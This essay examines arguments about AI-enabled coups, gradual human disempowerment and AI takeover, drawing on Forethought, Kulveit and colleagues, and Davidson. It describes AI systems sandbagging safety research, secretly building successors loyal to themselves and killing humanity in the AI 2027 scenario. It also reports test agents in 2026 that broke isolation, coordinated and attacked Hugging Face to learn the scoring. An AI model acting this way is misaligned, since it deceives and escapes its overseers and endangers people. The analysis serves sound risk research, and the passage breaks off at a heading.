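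There is also evidence against this, some of which Forethought gives in a footnote. In one dataset of the most expensive AI models, four groups produced all the models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty groups have produced them since. Competitors may also catch up cheaply or steal the leader's work. Forethought considers these points weaker than those on the other side, but that judgement seems to depend heavily on how much AI progress is expected to accelerate. If progress does not speed up much, a rival four months behind will have nearly the same tools. Davidson also told Filan that he expects AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because it is harder to give an AI system clear feedback on whether a political plan was good.

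These dangers can reinforce one another, but a coup would not need all of them. Davidson thinks a head of state could succeed with openly loyal military robots alone, even if they were only part of the army, as long as the rest stood aside. He is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. Arms manufacturers have been restrained because they need a country's soldiers to use their weapons, and because several firms supply each army and would have to conspire. Automation could remove both obstacles if one company's AI designed and operated most of the weapons.

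### How large an AI workforce could be

Forethought supports its case with an estimate of how much work AI could do by 2030:

1 to 10 billion copies × 5 times human working hours = the work of 5 to 50 billion people

The factor of five comes from working hours. A year has 8,760 hours, and the average American worker works about 1,800 of them, so a system that never stops works almost five times as long. A larger factor would be easy to justify, since the paper also predicts that AI systems will be more skilled than people.

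The estimate depends mostly on the number of copies, which in turn depends on the assumption that AI systems in 2030 will be as efficient as the human brain, meaning that they get as much useful work out of each computing operation. Nobody knows how many operations the brain performs. The paper uses a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second, and computers that could run 10 billion copies at the lowest figure could run only 1 million at the highest. Working five times human hours, those 1 million copies would do the work of 5 million people. The paper does give a range of 5 million to 50 billion workers in a footnote, and the billions in its main calculation are towards the top of that range. Even the figure of 5 million assumes that AI will match the brain's efficiency by 2030, which the calculation does not show.

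The difference affects what a ruler could do. Forethought says that an AI developer could put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does today. Worldwide, the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers do research and development of all kinds. Fifty billion AI workers would outnumber them 2,500 to one, but 5 million would be only a quarter as many. Five million might still outnumber the people working in one field, such as weapons research, though probably not by orders of magnitude.

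Software also cannot patrol a street by itself. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once they are mass-produced, but acknowledges that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task. The workforce estimate therefore applies more to replacing officials, analysts and researchers than to replacing soldiers and police, and a ruler with a billion AI clerks might still need humans to make arrests.

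### Why a regime without supporters could last

Dictatorships end for reasons that advanced AI might remove. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. A dictator also has to worry about his own supporters, who may abandon him when he looks weak or may want his job.

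Forethought argues that someone who had taken power with AI could replace everyone, including his closest allies, with loyal AI systems, leaving no inner circle to plot against him. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, since machines would be doing the work. Foreign intervention might also become impossible if very rapid AI progress had made his country far stronger than all the others. AI systems could also keep pursuing his goals long after his death.

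Social change might also slow. Drago and Laine point out that much social change comes from people who start without power and gain it through exceptional talent, as entrepreneurs, thinkers or politicians. If anyone with enough money could buy better talent than any human has, outsiders would have little chance of rising. They also cite a history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*, which attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. A ruler with an automated army would have much less to fear from revolution.

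Holding power for generations would require more of the machines than seizing it would. A coup might succeed with a small part of an army. To last indefinitely without supporters, a regime would need machines that did nearly all of the country's work, including their own maintenance, and that kept obeying it through many software replacements. A ruler who dismissed his allies would also lose the people most likely to notice that the AI systems had begun to pursue other goals. If he seized power before the economy was automated, he would have the same problem as the soldiers in Ghana. He could clear the streets, but he would still need people to grow food, run the power stations and unload the ships, and they could refuse.

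## The view that rulers would lose control as well

A ruler who replaced his soldiers, clerks and judges with machines would still have to get the machines to do what he wanted. The dependence argument, which concludes that a few people could rule everyone else, is based on the assumption that he could. Some writers accept most of that argument but doubt that any human group would stay in charge. They think the machines might not obey, and that even if they did, competition might force leaders to leave decisions to them.

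### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the argument from competition in January 2025, in their paper on gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
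2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
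5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can lead to losses in the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case in *Position*, a paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and called the outcome an existential catastrophe.

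The first three claims extend the dependence argument from the state to the economy and to culture, which in the paper covers beliefs, habits and every kind of art and media. The other three help explain why an elite might be unable to stop the process. For example, a company that sells something addictive already profits from misleading its customers and lobbying against regulation. If it gives AI systems the job of raising sales, they may do both better than its staff did. The systems would be doing what the owner wanted, who in turn would be doing what his shareholders wanted. This is why the paper argues that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

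In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud used the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution to argue against the idea that the machines' owners would be safe because they would receive the profits. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings likewise began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. In both cases, however, the people who gained wanted wealth or power for themselves. Machines that pursued only their owners' goals would not displace them in this way. The comparison therefore works only if something else takes power away from the owners, and in this account it is competition among them.

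The last step of the argument, from people losing influence to people dying, is the least developed. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period in which goods and services become very cheap. Trouble would start once the machine economy had grown enough to make land or energy scarce. A family living in luxury on an acre might then look wasteful, because the same land could support a great deal of machine activity. He told Wiblin that he had no decisive argument that people couldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever, but that they would be very vulnerable.

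### Competition punishes those who keep people in charge

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* gives the example of a hammer company whose boss has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. But a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and software that runs the business, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. The boss must copy the competitor or go bankrupt.

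The same pressure applies to the boss's job. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, so a company whose managers insist on reviewing those decisions would lose to one whose managers do not. The hammer company's owner would keep the company, but could not run it differently without going out of business. Human employees also become harder to keep over time. Training a manager takes years, while copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Employers pay social security contributions for people and almost nothing comparable for software. Once people expect software to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, so fewer are able to check the software later.

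Governments are under similar pressure from other governments. Suppose two hostile countries both use AI to run their air defences, and one of them requires a minister to approve every launch. If approval takes four minutes and a missile arrives in three, the approval comes too late, so the generals will ask the minister to give it in advance. He would then still hold office but no longer decide whether to launch. A dictator would have to do the same, because he would have no more time to decide.

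*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), co-written by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, describes how this could become permanent through a process it calls self-reinforcing dependence. AI systems would begin by writing emails and end up running whole departments and supply chains, at a pace that only more AI could match. Eventually, nobody could switch them off without cutting off people's livelihoods, and nobody would have the skills to take over. Kaczynski predicted much the same, but Hendrycks and colleagues add a military reason: a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be at the mercy of countries that had not. They expect control to slip away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

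Elections might not help. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects every party to promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, and then to find that it cannot afford to. He fears this rather than one particular party taking power and keeping it. He also thinks governments would restrict protest. Most people now have jobs and cannot block roads all day, but if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks the state would collapse unless it stopped them. On this view, a government might take away people's freedoms without wanting to. Kulveit and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from MacInnes and colleagues, who study how competition shapes states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

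This argument assumes that rulers have rivals. If one ruler used AI to dominate the whole world, no foreign army could take advantage if he took four minutes to approve a launch, and he could keep as many human advisers as he liked. The two pessimistic views therefore partly exclude each other, because the more completely one group wins, the less competition can force it to hand decisions to machines.

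### Advice that leaders cannot check

A leader who cannot judge the advice he gets can lose control even if he still makes every decision himself. Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He told Wiblin that this might improve government at first. Good politicians already depend heavily on advisers, and those who use AI will probably be more effective and represent their voters better. Presumably they will also win more elections, so politicians who insist on thinking for themselves may become rare.

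Ministers often fail to understand their human advisers too. Few finance ministers could check a central bank's forecasts, but they can question the economist who made them or ask another who trained elsewhere and is keen to find mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems' reasoning may be too complex for people to review, and that the review may itself depend on AI. If copies of the same two or three systems provide both the advice and the second opinion, both may contain the same mistake.

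People also lose skills they do not use. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that this leaves nobody who can fix a system when something goes wrong. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments may lose their experts even before machines replace them. For example, an economist who could forecast a financial collapse will leave a ministry that keeps moving her to the latest emergency. The ministry then has to rely on AI for long-term planning, and its remaining staff get even less practice.

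### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can do harm as well as correct mistakes. The state can regulate companies, voters can replace the government, and public opinion can turn against both. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A company that had grown rich by replacing its workers could likewise pay for campaigns against any law that would slow it down.

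The tobacco example supports both sides. Many governments eventually restricted smoking after doctors, lawyers and voters pressed them to. Correction was slow, but it worked while people still had influence in other institutions. The concern is that AI would reduce human influence in all of these institutions at about the same time.

They also argue that repairing one institution can weaken another. A basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies, for example, would replace lost wages but make people dependent on the state. If the state protects people from manipulative AI-generated media, it gains the power to decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would avoid this but also make the state more vulnerable to whatever AI had persuaded voters to believe.

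Culture is the least familiar part of this argument. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that machines can spread would not have this limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, and the articles became training data for later AI systems. A few lines of text can now make other companies' systems behave the same way. The paper acknowledges that Sydney did little harm. Sydney is evidence that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing, but not that such patterns could change how people vote.

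### From a purchasing office to parliament

An invented example shows how these losses could make one another worse. A country's health ministry spends $20 billion a year on medicines and equipment and employs 2,000 buyers. The minister wants lower prices, so the ministry has AI systems compare the bids. Prices fall by 8%, which saves $1.6 billion. The ministry keeps 200 of the buyers to approve the software's choices, and nobody in parliament objects.

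Suppliers soon start using AI to write bids that the ministry's software will score highly. The bids grow from fifty pages to five thousand, and prices and deliveries under the contracts begin to change every hour. The 200 buyers cannot read them, so the ministry gives them another program that summarises the first one's decisions. The buyers approve nearly everything. When they retire, the ministry struggles to replace them, because hardly anyone has trained for the job in years.

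Parliament's audit office is supposed to catch mistakes, but its auditors can no longer follow a payment through the contracts by hand. They buy software too, and judge it by whether its results match the ministry's records. The suppliers with the highest-scoring bids have become rich. They pay for research institutes and election campaigns, and they propose a law to abolish human approval, pointing out that it costs money and has not changed a decision in two years.

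One legislator asks whether hospitals are getting the equipment their patients need. The ministry's reply, the auditors' report and the briefing from her own staff all come from AI systems that use the same records, and all show that costs are down. Some doctors have complained, but she cannot tell whether their hospitals are typical. She could vote against the law, but she doesn't know what the ministry should buy instead or who would do the buying. Parliament passes it. The next year, the ministry lets the software decide what hospitals need as well as where to buy it. More money and decisions now go into contracts that nobody can read, and even fewer people could take the work back.

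Parliament has lost control, and nobody else has gained it. The minister cannot explain the purchases, and the suppliers' executives could not write a successful bid without their own software. If a small group had captured the ministry, a new government could at least dismiss that group, but here it would have nobody to dismiss and no staff to do the work another way.

Parliament could still have broken the loop cheaply by having fifty human auditors check a random sample of contracts by hand each year. If each auditor cost $200,000, the total would be $10 million, less than 1% of what the ministry saved. No country would lose a war by keeping them, so while competition is a good explanation of why an army might automate its decisions, it is a much weaker explanation of why a parliament would stop paying its auditors.

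### Nobody has a plan

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" to stop gradual disempowerment, but they suggest some partial measures. Researchers could track how many large corporate decisions AI systems make and how complicated new laws have become. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, or tax the income they generate. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because they sacrifice some of the benefits of AI and so give companies a reason to evade them. If only some countries adopted them, the most powerful economies might end up being those where people had the least influence.

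Sahoo tried to test such safeguards in a computer simulation. Without them, human institutions lost the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years. With procedures for contesting AI decisions and some protection for long-term priorities, they still lost it, but after 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from assumptions he built into his equations, so they make the argument more precise but add little evidence for it.

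The lack of a plan is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Kulveit and colleagues had only just named the problem when they wrote in early 2025, and they think people can still intervene. But their admission shows they have no solution to competition between states, since every measure they propose works better if rivals adopt it too.

### The race between states

Rivalry could also lead governments to use AI systems they have reason to distrust. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided that the highest acceptable risk was three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

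Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems that develop better AI systems without human help. If ten thousand copies of such a system each worked a hundred times as fast as a person, people could not follow the research. Even a tenfold overall speedup would fit ten years of progress into one. They think a government that ran this process at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control. But they think the race could still be stopped, because they expect governments to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks likely to give one country dominance.

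*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows such a race between the United States and China. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops an AI system called Agent-4, which does most of the company's research. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The US president wonders whether AI systems might be flattering him before betraying him, as people have done, and whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient.

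Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Its performance on some safety research improves when they disrupt its thinking slightly, as though it had been putting some effort into doing the work badly. The researchers want to go back to an older system, but the decision belongs to a committee of company leaders and government officials. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, and in this version of *AI 2027* the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

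Agent-4 then designs a successor to serve its own goals. The government deploys the new system throughout the military and in policymaking because it performs well and China is close behind. The system cites the race with China to argue for wider deployment, and most officials already agree. Once it has enough robots to manage without people, it kills everyone. By then, the government can no longer judge the system and is unlikely to switch it off.

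In *AI 2027*, if the committee votes to slow down, the researchers build a system aligned with the committee. This gives its ten members power over the future of humanity, which they use mostly well. If the committee votes against slowing down, its members end up dead. They are poorly placed to make this decision, because the senior officials and executives would lose a great deal of power by slowing down.

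The scenario's vote and two-month lead are invented, so neither shows how likely such a race is. The scenario compares predicting the strategy of a system more capable than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Its premise of a single leading company already looks doubtful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagines two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. A company with so small a lead would find it even harder to stop and investigate a warning.

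### How a human seizure of power could become an AI takeover

Duvenaud does not expect gradual disempowerment to run its full course. He told Wiblin that in the future he considers most likely, people lose some of their influence and then either fail to align an AI system or face a much faster takeover. The earlier losses would still matter, because fewer soldiers and officials would be left to resist.

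A human coup could also make an AI takeover easier. In an online discussion of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, one participant pointed out that the leader of such a coup would have to place unusual trust in his AI systems. Most people would oppose the coup, so he could not easily ask them to supervise the systems. If the systems were misaligned, he would be giving them weapons and authority with almost nobody to check them.

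A short story from Forethought shows the problem, although Forethought uses it to make a different point. Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On the advice of one of them, he orders the rest to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The systems are so advanced that no outside organisation can find the hidden loyalty, and military robots eventually help him take over the country. But without his researchers, Reeves could not check what the systems had built either. They could have made their successors loyal to them instead of him, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, and he would still have seen the same robots surround the White House.

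Misaligned systems might not remove the president straight away. He could sign treaties and reassure foreign governments, so they might leave him in office for as long as he was useful. He and everyone else would believe that he was in charge. A comment in the same discussion raises the question of whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover. The important question for the population is who could change the government's policy, and in this case the president could do so only when the systems had no objection.

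The participant who had warned that a coup leader must trust his systems also saw a reason for optimism. If AI systems are able to take over a country and then hand it to the person who told them to, alignment seems to be working. The strength of this evidence depends on what misaligned systems would have done. Suppose that before the coup, the systems are equally likely to be loyal or misaligned. Loyal systems always hand over power, and misaligned ones do so half the time because the leader is still useful to them. After a handover, the probability that they are loyal is

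(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If misaligned systems would always wait, the probability stays at 50%. The leader would get much better evidence by having independent experts examine the systems before he used them, but those experts might also discover the coup. Forethought recommends such audits because they would help prevent both kinds of takeover.

### How far AI agents obeyed in 2026

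By 2026, there was direct evidence that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, do not always stay within the limits their developers set. Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that on 20 July it found that its own agents had probably been responsible. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability.

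In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

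In September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but decided not to, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These cases are evidence against the assumption that machines will obey whoever owns them. OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and wanted them to stay inside it, yet more than half of them took part in an attack on another company. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to the agents. A government that used thousands of agents as officials could have the same difficulty. If it judged its tax agents by how much they collected, some might break into bank records to collect more, and the government might not find out until the bank reported it.

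The breach is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to rule. The agents seem to have been trying to get information about a test, and METR's account does not suggest that they were seeking political power. They were also doing an exercise that tests hacking ability, so they may have been far more likely to attack something than a program that pays pensions would be. One breach and one unreleased model are too little evidence to estimate how often machine officials would exceed their authority. Companies test their systems partly to find failures, and routine work that goes well does not make the news.

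People also kept control in both cases. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, and it gave up a planned release despite strong competition. This is evidence against the claim that competition always forces companies to deploy what they have built, although a company might decide differently if it were two months behind a rival instead of ahead.

The incidents give a ruler who is thinking of replacing his army with machines a reason to wait. Human soldiers may refuse an order, but a machine that exceeds its orders could start a war or turn on him. This unreliability makes a deliberate coup less attractive, at least to a leader who understands the risk. If he goes ahead anyway, because he underestimates the danger or fears that a rival will act first, it makes an AI takeover more likely.

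## The view that people would keep control

A leader who distrusts machines can test them for longer, keep some human soldiers, or agree with his rivals that nobody will deploy them. Tom Davidson, who expects AI to make coups easier, thinks somebody would nearly always use options like these to stay in charge. He examined Kulveit and colleagues' argument and concluded that its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. He does not see how everyone could lose control if AI systems did what people wanted.

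Davidson's optimism is narrow. He accepts that a government has less reason to serve its citizens if it doesn't need their work. Most of his objections would still hold in a country where forty people owned everything, so they offer little comfort to people without property or public office.

### The owners of the machines would get the income

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence once their labour is worth nothing. Davidson replies that people can also earn income from owning factories, data centres and software, which by default belong to humans. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, everything the economy produces goes to people as profit, rent or interest. The owners would not need any skill to keep up, because they could have AI systems invest for them, much as rich people now pay venture capitalists to do.

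Even if machines did earn wages, Davidson expects competition to keep them very low. Suppose an AI accountant costs $2 an hour to run and charges $10. Other companies can run more copies and charge less, until the price falls close to $2. The accountant then spends everything it earns on computing power, leaving nothing to save. If some machines still earned much more than they cost, the government could tax over half of that income and give the money to people.

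Competition may force owners to stop supervising their machines, but Davidson sees no reason why it would force them to give the machines the profits. A factory whose owner does no work can produce as much as a factory that owns itself.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He grants that humanity might live well as a rentier class, contributing little and collecting most of the surplus, and he considers this perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But he does not think owning capital is enough to secure it. Kulveit cites the essay on the difficulty of owning a share of everything while technology is transforming the whole economy.

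An index fund shows the problem. It buys shares in all the large companies on a stock exchange, so its investors benefit from growth without predicting which companies will succeed. This works as long as most growth comes from companies on the exchange. If the most valuable companies of the next decade are private or do not exist yet, the fund owns none of them, and they may bankrupt the companies it does own. When Davidson and his critics argued about this, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice was.

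That example suggests that people with access to the best investments would get ahead of everyone else, as Davidson expects. It does not show that machines would get ahead of people, because the same rules would keep out most AI systems too.

Kulveit also replies that ownership depends on the state. Shares are worth something only if courts and police enforce the owner's rights, and a tax on machines helps people only if the government passes on the money. Davidson answers that property already depends completely on the state. This is true, but most people can now still earn a living if they lose their savings. A pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing, and if nobody earned wages, everyone would be in her position.

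As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests that the government could tax AI, give each person a lump sum, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have incomes that did not depend on each year's budget. A later government could still confiscate the money, but taking away something people already own is usually harder than cutting a payment.

### What a small difference in growth would do

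People could start with nearly everything and still end up with a small share. Suppose machines direct 1% of a country's resources and people direct 99%. If the machines' resources grow by 12% a year and everyone else's by 10%, the two are equal after t years, where

1 × 1.12ᵗ = 99 × 1.10ᵗ

t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.12 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 255 years

If the machines' resources grow by 20% a year instead, it takes about 53 years. After another 25 years, machines would direct 90% of all resources.

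People would not be poor, because after 53 years of 10% growth they would have more than 150 times as much as they started with. Their disempowerment would be relative, and they might stay comfortable unless land or energy became scarce.

Spending could easily cause the smaller gap. If both sides earn 12% but people spend a sixth of their returns while machines reinvest everything, people's resources grow by only 10%. But this gap lasts only if people's spending grows as fast as their wealth. A household with $1 million that earns 12% and spends $20,000 a year gets 10% richer each year. Once it has $10 million, the same spending lowers its growth by only 0.2 percentage points. Davidson expects that even staying alive indefinitely would be cheap for someone with decent savings today.

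A gap of ten percentage points would need a stronger cause. Owners who insisted on approving every investment, for example, might miss most of the good ones. A company run by AI might use its early profits to copy its best systems and gain a lead that nobody could close. Slightly misaligned AI fund managers might divert part of their clients' returns into their own projects. Some people might refuse to invest in AI on principle, leaving its growth to people with fewer scruples.

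A tax could close either gap, since taking a sixth of a 12% return or half of a 20% return leaves 10%. But the government would have to identify the income first. Machines might organise themselves into companies whose accounts don't clearly separate investment from consumption. A data centre built to serve a company's customers looks much like one built because the company's AI systems want more copies of themselves.

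It also matters whether people can take their resources back. A pension fund manager directs billions of dollars that belong to other people, but nobody thinks she rules those people, because they can move their money. If owners could always dismiss their machines, it would matter much less that machines directed 90% of all resources.

### Whether ownership would still mean control

Kulveit doubts that formal rights would continue to give people real power. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money. Today the authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what the taxes are or how the money is spent. Shareholders might likewise receive an income on paper but have no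 influence over how it was earned or used.

British kings, however, lost their power through violence or the threat of it. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament. James II also defied it, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much narrower powers. Later monarchs gave up most of what remained after seeing revolutions in America and France. If this is the right comparison, we should expect machines to seize power violently in some countries and leaders elsewhere to surrender to avoid being overthrown. That would not be a gradual loss of control but an AI takeover, which Davidson already takes seriously.

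Ownership also does little for people if they stop wanting what is good for them. Davidson expects this problem to correct itself. Machines might produce nearly all news and entertainment, but people would still be the customers. Those who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit replies that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He says that anonymous Twitter accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks. If he is right, wealth does not protect people from ideas that poorer people spread. But the people running those accounts choose what to post, whereas Davidson expects the machines that produce culture to have human owners.

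Arguments for handing power to machines might not prevail just because AI produces more of them. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, though he opposed much of what it stood for, perhaps because few of the aristocracy's flatterers were as witty. AI could make wit plentiful. Suppose 1% of spending on AI-generated writing pays for arguments that people should keep power, and 99% pays for arguments that they should give it up. Both sides might still be about as entertaining as writing can be, and readers could choose the one they preferred. This is less reassuring if a recommendation program chooses for them, because they may then see arguments for giving up power 99 times as often.

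### A few leaders could agree to stop

On politics, Davidson objects that very few people would need to act, namely the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, they could ask where current policies were leading and get an honest answer, which would give them strong selfish reasons to change course. Even in the worst case, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had won.

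He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do badly if both cheat. Suppose two countries decide every year whether to keep people in command of their armies. If both do, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 1. A country that automates alone gets 5, and its rival gets nothing. In a single year, automating is always the better choice. But suppose each country would answer cheating by automating forever, and each values next year's points at a fraction d of this year's. Keeping the agreement is then at least as good as breaking it if

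3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d ÷ (1 − d)

This is true whenever d is at least 0.5, so leaders who care about next year at least half as much as this year would keep people in command.

The result assumes that the rival will be able to retaliate. If automating first lets one country defeat the other for good, it has no reason to hold back. One defender of the gradual disempowerment argument imagines a contest between two teams of people and AI systems, in which only the more powerful team will survive the week. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible, while the other tells its AI to do the same but keep people in charge. The first team should survive, but its human members will no longer be in command. Critics ask why both teams could not survive. Most rivalries between countries do not end with one destroying the other, and a country with slightly weaker AI might still deter an attack.

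Kulveit replies that Davidson overestimates how much control leaders have even now. He thinks that presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they nominally run, in exchange for money and status. A chief executive who stopped pursuing growth, for example, might soon lose the shareholders' support. Kulveit therefore expects institutions to have AI systems that serve institutional interests. He imagines asking one of these systems for advice. It politely confirms that people are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help, but says it cannot advise anyone on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

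Critics answer that powerful people would not set up such a system. Directors, shareholders and ministers all want to keep their positions, so each would oppose a change that took power away from them, even without agreeing to act together. This is plausible when leaders can see that they are giving up power, but less so when they give up a little at a time and gain something at each step. Some might even give up power knowingly. A researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper suggests that many would accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases. Anyone who refused might lose to rivals who accepted.

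Davidson found another obstacle when he tried to argue the other side. Before two countries could rely on each other's AI to keep an agreement, each would want its own AI to inspect the other's training data and code. But neither would admit an inspector that might pass its secrets to a rival, and neither could prove that its inspector was trustworthy without first letting the other country inspect it. The two countries would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperating, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them.

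Honest advice would help with some of this, since an AI system might propose a method of inspection or a fair division that no diplomat had thought of. But leaders would have to want honest advice, and many of them already choose bad advisers when better ones are available.

### Machines might make better decisions

Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a gain, and that refusing could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI systems understood what people wanted and were better at achieving it, people might get more of what they wanted by letting AI decide than by insisting on deciding everything themselves. Davidson compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

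We already accept this reasoning in ordinary life. A patient who lets a surgeon operate does not lose control of her health, and she would have much less if she had to operate on herself. But she chose the surgeon, can refuse the operation, and can sue if it goes wrong.

Kulveit asks whom the machines would be aligned with. If a government's AI serves the state in general, no person has real power over it, and ministers only approve what it has decided. If it serves the president, the country has changed from a republic to a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight this. Davidson asks why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. He also suggests that every citizen could have an AI to represent their political interests. That would give ordinary people an expert advocate, but no way to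 enforce what the advocate won for them.

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how well aligned the machines would be. Kulveit thinks people could lose control even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved of, and settled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson thinks such AI would leave much less to worry about. In his view, Kulveit's argument adds most to other accounts of AI risk if machines are somewhat misaligned but not trying to take power, and he doubts they would stay that way. He argues that companies could set millions of AI systems to work on the misalignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Those systems would probably make their successors better aligned if they were fairly well aligned themselves, and if they sabotaged the work, they would already be trying to take power.

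Companies might not use the improvements, though. The same co-author expects that making AI safer will often make it perform worse, so a company could know how to build a well-aligned system and still sell one that performs better. Even an obedient system might tell its owner that it could build a successor that would beat every competitor but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. If the owner accepted seven such offers in a row, with independent risks, the chance that all seven successors were aligned would be about 48% (0.9⁷).

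Davidson also thinks there would be time to respond. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might be irreversible by the time anybody recognised it, whereas people could study a gradual loss of influence as it happened and use better AI to correct it. He would therefore leave most of the work on this problem until later. But waiting works only if the people who notice the problem can still act on it. A government that discovers the problem after its experts have retired may have to rely on the machines to fix it.

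Kulveit accuses optimists of playing a shell game, in which they always rely on an institution that nobody is currently examining to protect human influence. They say that the state will support people who lose their wages, that owners can use their wealth if the state stops responding to them, and that good advice will save people if wealth stops working. This is a fair complaint about anyone who assumes that each institution will keep working while the others fail. Davidson answers that well-aligned AI, private wealth and public office would all have to fail at once for people to lose their influence, and that each would help protect the others.

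Davidson did construct a story in which they fail together. In it, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, so companies stop offering systems that warn about the loss of human influence. Governments want AI that justifies competing with their rivals. Eventually, even the people who run the companies can't get honest advice, because providing it would mean admitting that their products are dishonest. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, although he guesses that total disempowerment despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

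### People would fight back

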